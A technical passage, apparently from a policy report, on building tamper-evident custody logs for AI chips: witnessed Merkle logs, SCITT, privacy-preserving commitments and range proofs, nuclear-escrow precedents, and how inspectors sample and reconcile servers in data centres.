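In a map of three chips with the keys 001, 010 and 110, the right branch leads straight to 110, because no other key starts with 1. To prove that a chip with the key 111 has no entry, the keeper shows the verifier the leaf for 110 and the hash of the left branch, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. If 111 had an entry, the right branch would divide further to separate it from 110, and the root would be different.

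Each key leads to a single leaf with a single value, so the map can also prove that a chip has only one current holder. For 640,000 chips, such a proof would need about 20 hashes. The map cannot rule out a second holder if someone has enrolled the chip under two identities, because each identity would have its own key.

Combining a map with a log is already common in secure messaging, where an app has to give each user the right encryption keys for their contacts. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft standard from November, stores the map's new root and the time in a Merkle-tree log whenever the map changes. It also gives each new value for a user a new version number. If a custody log numbered a GPU's entries the same way, proofs that version 4 exists and version 5 does not would show that version 4 is the latest.

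A dishonest keeper might put the wrong value in the map even though the log was right. *Verifiable Index*, a design for adding such maps to existing logs, addresses this with a public rule for building the map. Anyone can read the log, apply the rule and check that the resulting root matches the keeper's. A regulator could do this every night, and second-hand buyers would then need only the short proofs. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda expected the design to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

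### Different logs for different people

A keeper can also cheat without changing any log a verifier has seen, by keeping two logs. It could show an export regulator a log in which 500 servers are still in their declared warehouse, and show the servers' buyer another that records the sale. Each log would have a valid root and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could do this, and conclude that users of their protocol have to trust each log.

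The regulator and the buyer could discover the fraud by comparing roots. But they may not know of each other, and an inspector inside a data centre may have only the network connection that the custodian provides. Witnesses make the comparison in advance:

1. The keeper sends each witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and, if it is correct, signs the new root and adds the time.
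3. The witness stores the new root in place of the old one.
4. Verifiers reject any root without signatures from enough witnesses.

An honest witness that has signed a root from the regulator's log will not sign one from the buyer's log, because no valid consistency proof connects the two roots. A witness needs to store only one root for each log, and Valsorda found that collecting the signatures added less than a second to each update.

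The number of signatures matters. If there are n witnesses and verifiers require k signatures, any two sets of k signatures have at least

2k − n

witnesses in common, and the keeper needs all of these to sign both logs. If verifiers require five signatures from seven witnesses, the keeper has to corrupt at least three. The log also keeps working if two witnesses go offline.

With three signatures from ten witnesses, the formula gives a negative number, so the keeper would not have to corrupt anyone. It could show one log to three honest witnesses and a different log to three others. Valsorda's remedy is to give the log's monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses. Three plus eight is more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both the log shown to users and the log shown to monitors.

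Witnesses also have to be independent of the keeper and of each other. Valsorda's demonstration service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, one of which his own company runs. A dishonest operator in that position could show two different logs by signing both with its own witness and getting a different outside witness to sign each. For a custody log, the signature of the keeper's own witness should therefore not count toward the required number. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 dedicated witness devices are in use in different places, but one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for all of them. A verifier worried about pressure on Google might count them as one witness.

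Software can also get this count wrong. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library counted confirmations without checking that they came from different operators, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

Even if the witnesses are honest, the keeper can hide this month's sales by showing an inspector last month's root. The inspector can catch this by checking the time in each witness's signature.

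### The SCITT standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Certificate Transparency specifications, has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Its architecture became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, gives only software examples but states that the design also works for statements about hardware.

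A supplier signs a statement about an item and sends it to a "transparency service", which corresponds to the keeper of a custody log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for which statements it accepts. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

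The service has to record its policy in the same log, so an auditor can see which rules applied on any date. For a custody log, the service might reject a sale unless the keyed map lists the seller as the current holder. If someone tried to sell the same server twice, the service would then reject the second sale immediately, and nobody would have to find the conflict later.

The SCITT standard would need some additions. Each statement has one issuer, but a hardware transfer needs signatures from both custodians. Each custodian could register a statement about the same server, and verifiers could treat the transfer as complete once both statements are in the log. The standard also requires that everyone see the same sequence of statements but leaves the method to whoever builds the log, so the parties would still have to choose witnesses.

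Work on the remaining documents continues. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the programming interface as approved and in final editing. On 17 December, the IETF's steering group was due to consider a receipt format for ledgers in protected hardware.

The closest match to a custody log is an individual proposal that the working group has not adopted. Aoki (2026), in *Applying SCITT to Hardware, IoT Device, and Cloud Compute Resource Supply Chains*, suggests statements for when a device is repaired, has a component replaced, changes owner or is securely disposed of, and further statements that would link these into a history of the device. Aoki leaves the rules for judging hardware to other standards because the working group may not have the authority to write them.

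### Witnesses, protected hardware or a blockchain

Witnesses are one way to guard against a dishonest log keeper. Another is to run the log inside an enclave, a part of a processor that shields programs and data even from the machine's operator. A third is a blockchain, in which many computers hold copies of the record and follow a common procedure to agree on each addition.

| Arrangement | Whom a verifier has to trust | What they could do if they colluded |
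|---|---|---|
| Witnessed log | Enough of the witnesses. With five signatures from seven, at most two can be dishonest | The keeper and three witnesses could show different logs to different people |
| Ledger in protected hardware | The processor's maker, and whoever writes and approves the ledger's software | They could run altered software that passes for the real program, and rewrite the ledger |
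| Blockchain | Enough of the computers that approve additions, often more than half or two-thirds | They could keep entries out, or replace part of the history |

In every case, a custodian who had saved an old receipt could show that the current record contradicts it, so the collusion would deceive only people who had nothing to compare the record with.

Protected hardware suits a company that wants to guard against its own staff. Microsoft's Azure confidential ledger uses such hardware, and ShubhraS (2021), in *Record Confidential Transaction Logs with Azure Confidential Ledger*, says that its enclaves limit Microsoft's own access to the machines that run the ledger. Enclaves would reassure a foreign government less, because a state that suspects American chip makers of helping to hide GPUs has no reason to trust a ledger whose integrity depends on an American processor.

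A blockchain is most useful when its users cannot agree on who should write the record. Malvai and colleagues identify this as the main difference from the other designs, and it is why blockchains need a procedure for reaching agreement. A custody log avoids this problem because the chip makers, carriers and cloud companies that write entries are known and sign their names. Companies have tried blockchains for hardware anyway. Microsoft's *Supply Chain Transformation* describes a blockchain-based system for its cloud hardware supply chain, where traceability had been poor, especially for raw materials.

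A public blockchain could still have a small role as a place to publish the log's root. If the keeper posted the root there once a day, everyone would see the same value, as they would with the newspaper notices that Bayer and colleagues suggested.

Witnesses look like the best choice for an AI custody log because the parties can appoint witnesses with opposing interests. Two rival states could each run one and accept only roots signed by both witnesses. Neither state could then be deceived without its own witness's help. Either could still stop the log by refusing to sign, so the states would have to agree beforehand on what happens if one does.

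Regulators and other large users should keep a full copy of the log as well. At two kilobytes per entry, two million entries take up only four gigabytes. If the log's keeper went out of business, a regulator could continue the log from a full copy, but not from proofs alone.

### Project Odyssey

Microsoft has used a tamper-evident record system, Project Odyssey, for hardware in its own data centres (Microsoft blog post, 29 August 2023). The system tracks security chips attached to servers, such as the TPM and Microsoft's own Cerberus chip.

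Suppliers upload a signed list of the chips' identities to a database, and the Azure confidential ledger protects the list against later changes. Suppliers can then check the identities each time they assemble devices into components, servers and racks. Microsoft makes further checks when the racks reach a data centre. Before a server can run customers' work, it must pass an attestation that can check its identity against the list again. Microsoft expects to repeat the attestation periodically. If someone swaps a motherboard, the new security chip will not match the record, and Microsoft can remove the server and investigate.

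Lenovo, one of the suppliers, said in the post that it used the process in its component factories and the factories where it assembles complete systems. It also adds its own data to the record.

The project's status is less clear. Microsoft last edited the post in June 2025 without announcing an end to the project, but the post gives no count of servers or detected swaps. The ledger itself is still a commercial product. It became generally available in July 2022, according to *Latest innovations in Azure confidential computing* (VikasBhatia, 2022), and Microsoft (2025) listed it as available in a presentation on its security hardware. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* describes a similar Microsoft process based on Caliptra, an open design for security chips, and that process may have taken over some of the project's work.

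Odyssey is good evidence that large suppliers can produce signed identity lists as part of normal manufacturing. It is weaker evidence about a log for regulators, because Microsoft built it to protect itself as a buyer. The checks in the post are meant to catch a device that arrives without being on the list. An export regulator would worry more about a listed device that never arrives, or that leaves two years later. Someone could find the devices that never arrived by comparing the supplier's list with the arrivals. To catch devices that leave later, Microsoft would also have to record departures and let an outsider check those records.

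### When the cryptography ages

Records about a GPU may need to outlast the algorithms that protect them. Confidence in an algorithm can end suddenly, as it did with the HAWK signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures and had come through two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

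Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no records were at risk. If a custody log had relied on it, the keeper would have had to re-seal the log. The procedure for re-sealing depends on which algorithm has weakened.

If a signature algorithm weakens, a forger might be able to sign false entries in a custodian's name. The old entries remain safe if their hashes are already in the tree. The keeper and the witnesses each sign the current root once with a new algorithm, which protects all two million earlier entries because the root covers them. The custodians do not have to sign their old entries again, since the log shows that those signatures existed before anyone could forge them. Owners would need new receipts, and Birkholz and colleagues allow a service to issue a new receipt for an old statement with a different key or algorithm.

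A weak hash function is more serious, because the tree is made of hashes. As with old time stamps, the renewal has to cover the documents themselves, so a new signature on the old root is not enough. The keeper has to build a second tree from the full entries with a stronger hash function. Before the old function fails, witnesses or other verifiers have to read both sets of entries and confirm that they are identical, which is far more work than checking a consistency proof.

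Rebuilding the tree would take a computer seconds or minutes, but finding the original files could take much longer. Many entries contain only the hash of a seal photograph or an attestation report, so the keeper needs the files themselves to compute new hashes. If a bankrupt reseller held the only copy of some photographs, the keeper could no longer renew their old hashes.

A keeper can reduce the risk by having every root signed with two unrelated algorithms from the start. A forger would then have to break both, and the witnesses would have time to replace the weaker one. HAWK is a reason not to depend on a new algorithm alone, even one that experts have studied for years.

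Re-sealing cannot repair the device keys that manufacturers burn into GPUs. If the signature algorithm behind those keys failed, anyone could forge new attestations, and owners could not replace the keys in existing hardware. Attestations already in the log would still be useful evidence of the past, but for new inspections, verifiers would have to rely more on physical seals and hardware fingerprints.

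### False entries are permanent too

None of these methods tests whether an entry is true. Witnesses do not examine the log's contents, according to Transparency.dev, so they would sign a root that covers entries for servers that do not exist. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Aoki calls reading too much into such evidence the main risk in applying SCITT to hardware, since a receipt may be valid while the claim about the hardware is false.

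The log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so custodians have to correct mistakes by adding to it. If a clerk records eight GPUs in a server that has seven, the correction is a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain. A verifier should expect some corrections in any large log and look at when they appear. A custodian who corrects 40 entries the day after learning of an inspection should have to explain each of them.

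Permanent entries make lying riskier if investigators can find the hardware. Suppose a seller and a buyer both sign an entry stating that 500 servers are in a warehouse, and investigators later find those servers in another country. Neither company can delete the entry or claim that its wording was different, and the signatures show whose keys approved it.

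## Proving facts about an inventory without publishing it

A log is easiest to check when anyone can read it, but few custodians of AI hardware would agree to publish theirs, because outsiders would learn a lot from even routine entries.

| What the log records | What a competitor or rival state could learn |
|---|---|
| The GPUs each custodian holds | A company's computing power, and how fast it is growing |
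| Sites | Which buildings to spy on or attack |
| Outgoing and incoming custodians | A chip maker's customers and a cloud company's suppliers |
| Repairs | How often each product fails |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the code running on a government's chips could one day be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. A list of the chips would show a rival where that code runs, though not the code itself. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and prefer declarations that use technology to protect confidentiality.

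The simplest protection is to show the list only to the verifier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors compare serial numbers in a data centre with those reported to the US Commerce Department. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would require AI chip inventories, cites a classified agreement under the 1991 START I treaty through which rival states exchanged the locations of their strategic arms. A custodian that does not trust the verifier with the whole list needs a way to prove facts about it without handing it over.

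### Why hashing a serial number does not hide it

If a custodian published a hash of each 13-digit serial number instead of the number itself, an outsider could still recover the whole list by guessing. There are only 10¹³ possible numbers, so a computer that tries ten billion a second can hash them all in about 17 minutes. It needs only one pass because it can compare each guess with every published hash.

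The hash of a device certificate is much harder for an outsider to guess, but the chip maker has a copy of every certificate and could look up the hashes immediately.

A salted commitment solves both problems by adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

C = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the fact to hide, r is the salt and C is the commitment that the custodian publishes. With a 256-bit salt, guessing m is useless unless the attacker can also guess r. To open the commitment, the custodian reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes C. The custodian cannot open it to a different fact later, because that would require finding a hash collision.

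### Opening selected entries

In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) commit to each field of an entry separately, so the custodian can reveal one field without revealing the others. A single commitment to the whole entry would require the custodian to reveal every field at once. They give each field its own salt and combine the commitments in a small Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment to the entry.

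A custody entry with the 11 fields described earlier would fit in a tree with 16 leaves. An inspector who wants to know where a server should be could proceed as follows:

1. The inspector asks the custodian to open the server's identifier and place.
2. The custodian supplies the two values, their salts and the hashes needed to recompute the entry's root.
3. The inspector recomputes the root and checks an inclusion proof that the entry is in the witnessed log.
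4. The inspector compares the two values with the machine.

The supplier, the previous owner and the repair history stay hidden. Each step took less than a second in Perry and Zhukov's prototype: 0.16 seconds to commit to an entry, 0.59 seconds to prepare an inclusion proof and 0.08 seconds to check it. The prototype calculates all its salts from one secret key, so the custodian does not have to store millions of them. Anyone who stole that key could also calculate the salts and then guess the serial numbers.

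The inspector also needs to know that the custodian has not opened an out-of-date entry. The keyed map described earlier can prove which entry is the latest, but its keys would reveal which chips are in the log. To prevent this, the log's keeper can apply a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to turn each chip's identifier into a random-looking position in the map. The keeper can then prove to an inspector that the position is correct. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) uses such functions to arrange customers' accounts in a tree.

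A log that hides the fields also has to hide signatures, because a visible signature would identify the custodian. It has to hide the previous-event field too, or readers could follow each server from owner to owner. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer use that field to spot a seller who sells the same server twice.

Selective opening cannot reveal a server that has no entry. It also cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start, unless the inspector compares the opened values with the hardware.

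### Proving a total

A regulator may want to know how many GPUs a company has without learning how many are at each site. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem when they try to show the total they owe customers without revealing each balance.

One solution is a sum tree, a Merkle tree in which every node also contains the total of the numbers beneath it. The details matter, as an early design shows. It hashed only the sum of each pair:

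H(v₁ + v₂ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂)

Suppose a company has 300 servers at site A and 200 at site B, but reports a total of 300. It tells the inspector at A that B has none, and the inspector at B that A has 100. Both inspectors get a sum of 300 and the same hash, so both accept the false total. Chalkias and colleagues recommend hashing the two numbers separately:

H(v₁ ‖ v₂ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂)

The company would now need one hash to match two different pairs of numbers.

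This tree still tells each inspector how many servers the neighbouring site has. A Pedersen commitment hides the number but still allows addition:

C = gᵛ × kʳ

Here v is the number of GPUs at a site, r is random, and g and k are public values in a mathematical group where nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. Multiplying the commitments for two sites gives a commitment to their total:

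C₁ × C₂ = g^(v₁ + v₂) × k^(r₁ + r₂)

The company publishes a commitment for each site, and anyone can multiply the commitments together. The company then reveals only the overall total and the sum of the random numbers used in the commitments. It can add empty sites to hide how many real ones it has.

The calculation is trivial for a few hundred sites but takes longer if each of many custodians has its own entry. Mohamed and Karame tested DAPOL+, a hidden sum tree, with 65,536 entries in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026). Producing a proof for every entry took 240 seconds, and an auditor needed 40 minutes to check the total. These designs have also needed several repairs. Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues list a flaw in the original 2014 scheme and another in how DAPOL, the predecessor of DAPOL+, hid the number of users.

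Customers can check their own entries to see whether an exchange has left out their balances, but a hidden GPU has no customer to check for it. An inspector at a site can check that the site's count is in the total, and a chip maker could do the same for its deliveries. Neither check helps if whoever makes it is part of the fraud. Mohamed and Karame describe how an exchange could persuade a customer to let it record her balance as zero during an audit, in return for paying her first. If anyone noticed, she could claim to be a victim.

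Their remedy requires the customer to sign every change to her entry, so she cannot later deny having agreed to it. For chips, the buyer would similarly sign its declared number of chips. This would make a colluding buyer easier to prosecute, but would not reveal the missing chips.

Sum trees are also designed to catch only understated totals. Chalkias and colleagues assume that the company has no reason to overstate its total. This is reasonable for debts, and for a state that has to keep its number of chips below a limit, but wrong for a buyer who has secretly sent servers abroad and needs to show that they are still in the warehouse. The replicas in the Supermicro case would have served to overstate a total. A regulator worried about overstatement needs evidence that each declared GPU exists, such as an attestation.

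### Proving that a total is under a limit

A treaty might limit each state to 100,000 GPUs without requiring it to reveal how many it has. A state could use a zero-knowledge range proof to show that it complies. This kind of proof shows that a hidden number lies between two public limits and reveals nothing else about the number.

If the limit is L and the hidden total is T, the state proves that L − T is not negative. Anyone can calculate a commitment to L − T by dividing gᴸ by the commitment to T. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs*, describe a common method, which works here as follows:

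1. The state writes L − T in binary and commits to each digit.
2. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1. For a digit b, it can commit to another number a and prove that a × b = 0 and a + b = 1.
3. It proves that the digits, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to L − T.

A state with 64,000 GPUs is 36,000 below the limit of 100,000, and that difference fits into 17 binary digits. With 100,001 GPUs, the difference would be −1. The group's arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so −1 becomes a number far too large for 17 binary digits, and the state cannot complete the proof.

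Each site's number needs its own range proof to show that it isn't negative. Otherwise, the state could add an imaginary site with −50,000 GPUs to bring its total under the limit. Mohamed and Karame's system includes a range proof for every entry. With 65,536 entries, creating the overall proof took about four seconds on one processor core, and checking it took 0.07 seconds. Older methods are more demanding. According to Princeton CITP's *Provisions*, the proofs for a large exchange in an earlier system took up tens of gigabytes and required about an hour of computing.

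The proof covers only the numbers that the state committed to. A state with 64,000 declared GPUs and 50,000 hidden ones would pass. A state could also pass and then receive a large shipment the next day. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes both weaknesses in exchanges' proofs, and adds that hiding individual balances makes omissions harder for outsiders to find. Frequent proofs would help with the timing problem. Detecting omissions requires outside evidence, such as the factory records described earlier.

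### Finding a chip in two logs

Two companies could pass separate inspections by each declaring the same 500 servers as its own. A keyed map prevents this within a single log, but rival states may insist on separate logs, which someone would then have to compare.

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In a simple version, the keeper of one log has a secret number a and the keeper of the other has a secret number b. Each hashes its chips' identifiers and raises the results to its own secret power. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's values to its own power. An identifier x that is in both lists gives the same value either way:

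(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

The keepers learn which chips match and roughly how long the other list is. Faster protocols can compare two lists of a million items in less than six seconds over an ordinary office connection.

The protocol does not check whether the lists are accurate. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest party could leave items out to hide a match. If the identifiers are easy to list, like 13-digit serial numbers, that party could also enter many invented ones and learn which the other side has. Gong and colleagues make each party commit to its list in a Merkle tree beforehand, so that it cannot change the list for the comparison. The tree could already contain invented numbers, so the keepers should also accept only identifiers that the chip maker has signed.

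Both logs must describe the same moment. A GPU that one company sold to the other on Tuesday would appear in both if the seller's log was from Monday and the buyer's was from Wednesday. Like the keyed map, the comparison would also miss a chip with two identities.

### The escrow for nuclear declarations

The closest worked-out precedent for a hidden inventory comes from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) examines ways to encourage early declarations, because most states were reluctant to make them. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start, but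 the list could become a set of targets if the talks failed.

In the proposed escrow, North Korea would commit to the complete list immediately but reveal it one site at a time. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, which gives 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points. Each point has a leaf in a Merkle tree, and the leaf holds a commitment to either the details of a site there or a statement that there is none. They expect only 100 to 200 real sites, and the commitments do not reveal which points have one. North Korea would publish only the root of the tree, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

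The commitment for a site has two levels. The outer level contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a random number from each side. North Korea's number acts as the salt, and the inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The inner level lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could therefore reveal a site's existence months before revealing its contents.

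The process would then go as follows:

1. North Korea freezes production and agrees not to move weapons between sites. Satellites watch for movements.
2. It opens the commitment for one site, and inspectors visit to check the details and tag the items they find.
3. The two sides repeat this as the talks progress. Random selection would give the inspectors more confidence, but North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that the United States already knows about.
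4. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that leaf.
5. If the leaf contains a site, inspectors wait for its turn. If the leaf is empty, they make a special inspection.

The last two steps give North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start. It cannot add a site to the tree after the United States discovers the site, and an empty leaf at the location of a real site would prove that North Korea had lied.

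The number of challenges needs to be limited, because an opponent that could ask about every point would soon know where every site is. With 150 sites, random guessing would find a site about once in every 1,000 attempts. Each challenge also reveals to the inspected state what the other side suspects, so intelligence agencies might be unwilling to use their best information.

### From warheads to chips

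A state could use the same grid for its data centres with little change. It would commit to the number and types of GPUs at each location, then open one site at a time. In a related proposal for missile silos, the UN's disarmament research institute suggests using public random numbers to choose what to show (UNIDIR, 2025).

Chip inventories are easier to verify than warhead inventories for two reasons. Many chips already contain a device key, so inspectors don't have to attach a tag to recognise a GPU they saw at another site. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023, which makes a registry easier to enforce. A state could prove a hidden total and let a verifier compare it with the chipmakers' deliveries, whereas no independent company publishes warhead sales.

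The freeze is much harder to reproduce with GPUs. A fleet of 100,000 might have 14 replacements a day, as in the earlier example, so a commitment made in January would be wrong by February. A satellite also cannot distinguish a lorry full of GPUs from one full of ordinary servers. Philippe and colleagues suggest making new commitments periodically, each signed and linked to the last, but their scheme does not check movements between commitments.

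In Perry and Zhukov's "Warhead Passport", whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner sends the other state a new commitment with a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. For example, a rule might require a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train, the owner marks the event as an exception and explains it. The other state cannot tell which commitments concern the same warhead until it asks the owner to open the links between them.

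Each proof took about 33 minutes to generate, after four minutes of preparation, but 23 milliseconds to check. Storing the commitments and answers for 10,000 events a day over 30 years would take about 22 gigabytes. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, with 25 entries per server over an assumed five-year life, would produce about 170 entries a day. At Perry and Zhukov's speeds, five cloud machines running continuously could generate all the proofs. A technician could send the commitment immediately and the proof later.

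Much of this time comes from the political choice to have the prototype use an American and a Russian hash function together, so that anyone cheating would have to find a collision in both. Neither function suits zero-knowledge proofs. Perry and Zhukov estimate that one designed for them would need less than a hundredth of the work.

The passport also depends on accurate national databases. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep theirs accurate, since losing track of a warhead could lead to theft or terrorism. A cloud company wants accurate stock records too, but a few missing GPUs would cost it only money. A company that was diverting chips could keep accurate records for its own use and generate valid proofs from a second, false set.

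## Checking the log against the machines in a data centre

Reconciliation means comparing the log with the hardware at a site and explaining every difference. A company that shows outsiders false records risks being caught this way, because inspectors will ask to see the machines. They usually can't check every machine in a large data centre, so they need to choose machines that the operator could not have prepared for them.

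### Before the visit

The inspectors first settle which version of the log they will test. They obtain the latest root, check the witnesses' signatures and times, and keep a copy. They do this before telling the operator that they are coming, because an operator with advance notice could add false repair records for servers it cannot produce.

Legitimate work on the servers continues after the log's root is computed, so when the inspectors arrive, they ask for the newer entries and a consistency proof. They look closely at any server whose entry changed after the operator received notice of the visit.

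Inspectors also need a rack map, which shows the room, rack and position of every server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a procedure for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Before an inspection, the company would send its rack map, export licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, and shipping and receiving logs.

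The company would also send the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and the inspectors would check them again at the door. These checks are meant to catch impostors. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

The operator should sign the map and put its hash in the log before anyone draws the sample of servers. Otherwise, staff could change the map once they knew which servers the inspectors wanted to see.

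### Drawing the sample

Both sides have reasons to worry about how the inspectors choose which servers to check. An operator that knew the choice in advance could bring in just those servers from elsewhere. An inspector from a rival state could pick servers used by a customer it wanted to spy on, and a bribed inspector could avoid checking an empty room.

A draw that neither side controls would deal with both problems. Before the visit, the inspectors choose a long secret number, s, and publish a commitment to it. Once the root, the map and this commitment are fixed, a public beacon publishes a random value, v. The inspectors then calculate

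seed = H(root ‖ map ‖ s ‖ v)

and give every server in the log a ticket, where i is the server's identifier:

ticket = H(seed ‖ i)

The inspectors check the servers with the lowest tickets. They cannot influence which servers are selected, because they chose s before anyone knew v, and the operator cannot work out the list without knowing s. After the inspection, the inspectors reveal s so that the operator can repeat the calculation and confirm that they checked the servers that were drawn.

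The inspectors should name the servers in small batches, just before walking to them. If the operator received 300 positions at nine in the morning, it might have time to bring a missing server back from another building by the afternoon.

### At the rack

The inspectors use the map to find each server themselves. They compare its printed serial number with the log, and its physical seal with the photograph or signed reading taken when the seal was attached. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also recommends examining the labels for tampering and checking that the equipment works, a test the Supermicro replicas would have failed. The paper treats serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation by a powered-on chip as slower but stronger confirmation.

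Inspectors at a server can rule out most relayed answers by unplugging its network cables, connecting their own laptop to its management port and sending a fresh challenge. The reply then has to come from that machine, unless someone has hidden a radio link inside. All the GPUs in the server should answer, because a server with seven GPUs looks much like one with eight from the outside.

Unplugging a server interrupts its work, and losing one server can halt a training run on thousands of GPUs. The operator will therefore want to move work off each batch first, so it must learn the positions a little earlier than the inspectors would like. This is another reason to keep the batches small.

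Boxed hardware is harder to check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months at data centres (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Inspectors would have to open randomly chosen boxes and power on the contents, which requires a test bench with suitable power and cooling. If the site has no bench, they can read the seal and label, record the attestation as "not done", and come back after installation. The server should not count as verified until then.

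BIS or its auditors would take time-stamped, geotagged photographs of each item they check and save a copy of the matching inventory record. Their final report would list the serial numbers checked, the differences found and any explanations or corrections. With a custody log, the inspector and the operator would also sign a new entry for each server checked, recording its seal reading and attestation result.

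### From the floor back to the log

Tickets drawn from the log can reveal a server that is listed but not in the building. A server that is in the building but missing from the log has no ticket, so this method cannot reveal it.

Inspectors therefore need a second sample, drawn from physical locations. They number every slot in every rack, including slots that the map shows as empty, and every shelf in the storerooms. They then visit a random selection of these slots and shelves, identify whatever is there and look it up in the log.

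Since the operator drew the map, the inspectors should walk through the building before numbering the places to be sampled. If the map leaves out a locked room, nothing in that room will be sampled. Coolant pipes or thick bundles of cable that run through a wall are good reasons to ask what is on the other side, and power readings can also point to equipment there.

Bloomberg made a check of this kind in November 2026. A Chinese company had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a loan, and the loan filings included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shipping this generation of chips to China without an American licence has always been illegal. Gigabyte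 declined to say who had bought the rack.

Gigabyte later traced serial numbers from the site to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, a Czech article that cites Reuters. The company said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. With a custody log, an investigator could have found the last recorded custodian in one search, without waiting for the manufacturer to cooperate, but sampling from the log would never have led anyone to the Shanghai site.

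### Several sites at once

Suppose an operator has two sites, A and B, an hour apart, and keeps 200 unlogged servers at B. If inspectors visit B on Monday and A on Wednesday, the operator can move the servers to A before Monday and back to B on Tuesday, and neither inspection will find them.

If inspectors read only the labels on boxed stock, staff can use a similar trick by relabelling one set of boxes overnight and showing it twice. This is much harder with powered-on servers, because each has its own device keys.

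Visiting both sites on the same morning would prevent these tricks, but an operator with a dozen sites would require many teams. Inspectors could use fewer teams by banning movements between sites for a few days and putting cameras on the loading docks. They could then challenge every powered-on server at about the same time and send teams to a few sites chosen at random. For boxed servers at the other sites, they would still have to rely on the seals.

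The draw of sites to inspect should include small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training, which spreads one training run over several locations, could let sites with around 5,000 chips each take part in a prohibited run. An operator that expected inspectors only at its largest sites would keep its unlogged servers at smaller ones.

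The same report proposes first counting the chips at each data centre, then using security cameras to check that the declared chips stay there. Later inspections could concentrate on anything the cameras recorded being moved.

### How many machines to check

Suppose the log lists N GPUs, d of them are missing, and the inspectors check n at random. The chance that they happen to miss all d is

(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − d + 1))

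with one factor for each missing GPU. The numbers under the fractions run from N down to N − d + 1, and their average is N − (d − 1)/2. Using this average in every factor makes them all equal. If b is the chance of missing all d that the inspectors are willing to accept, the number of checks they need is then

n = (1 − b^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Nuclear inspectors plan in much the same way. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA considers the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA's formula also approximates the exact probability.

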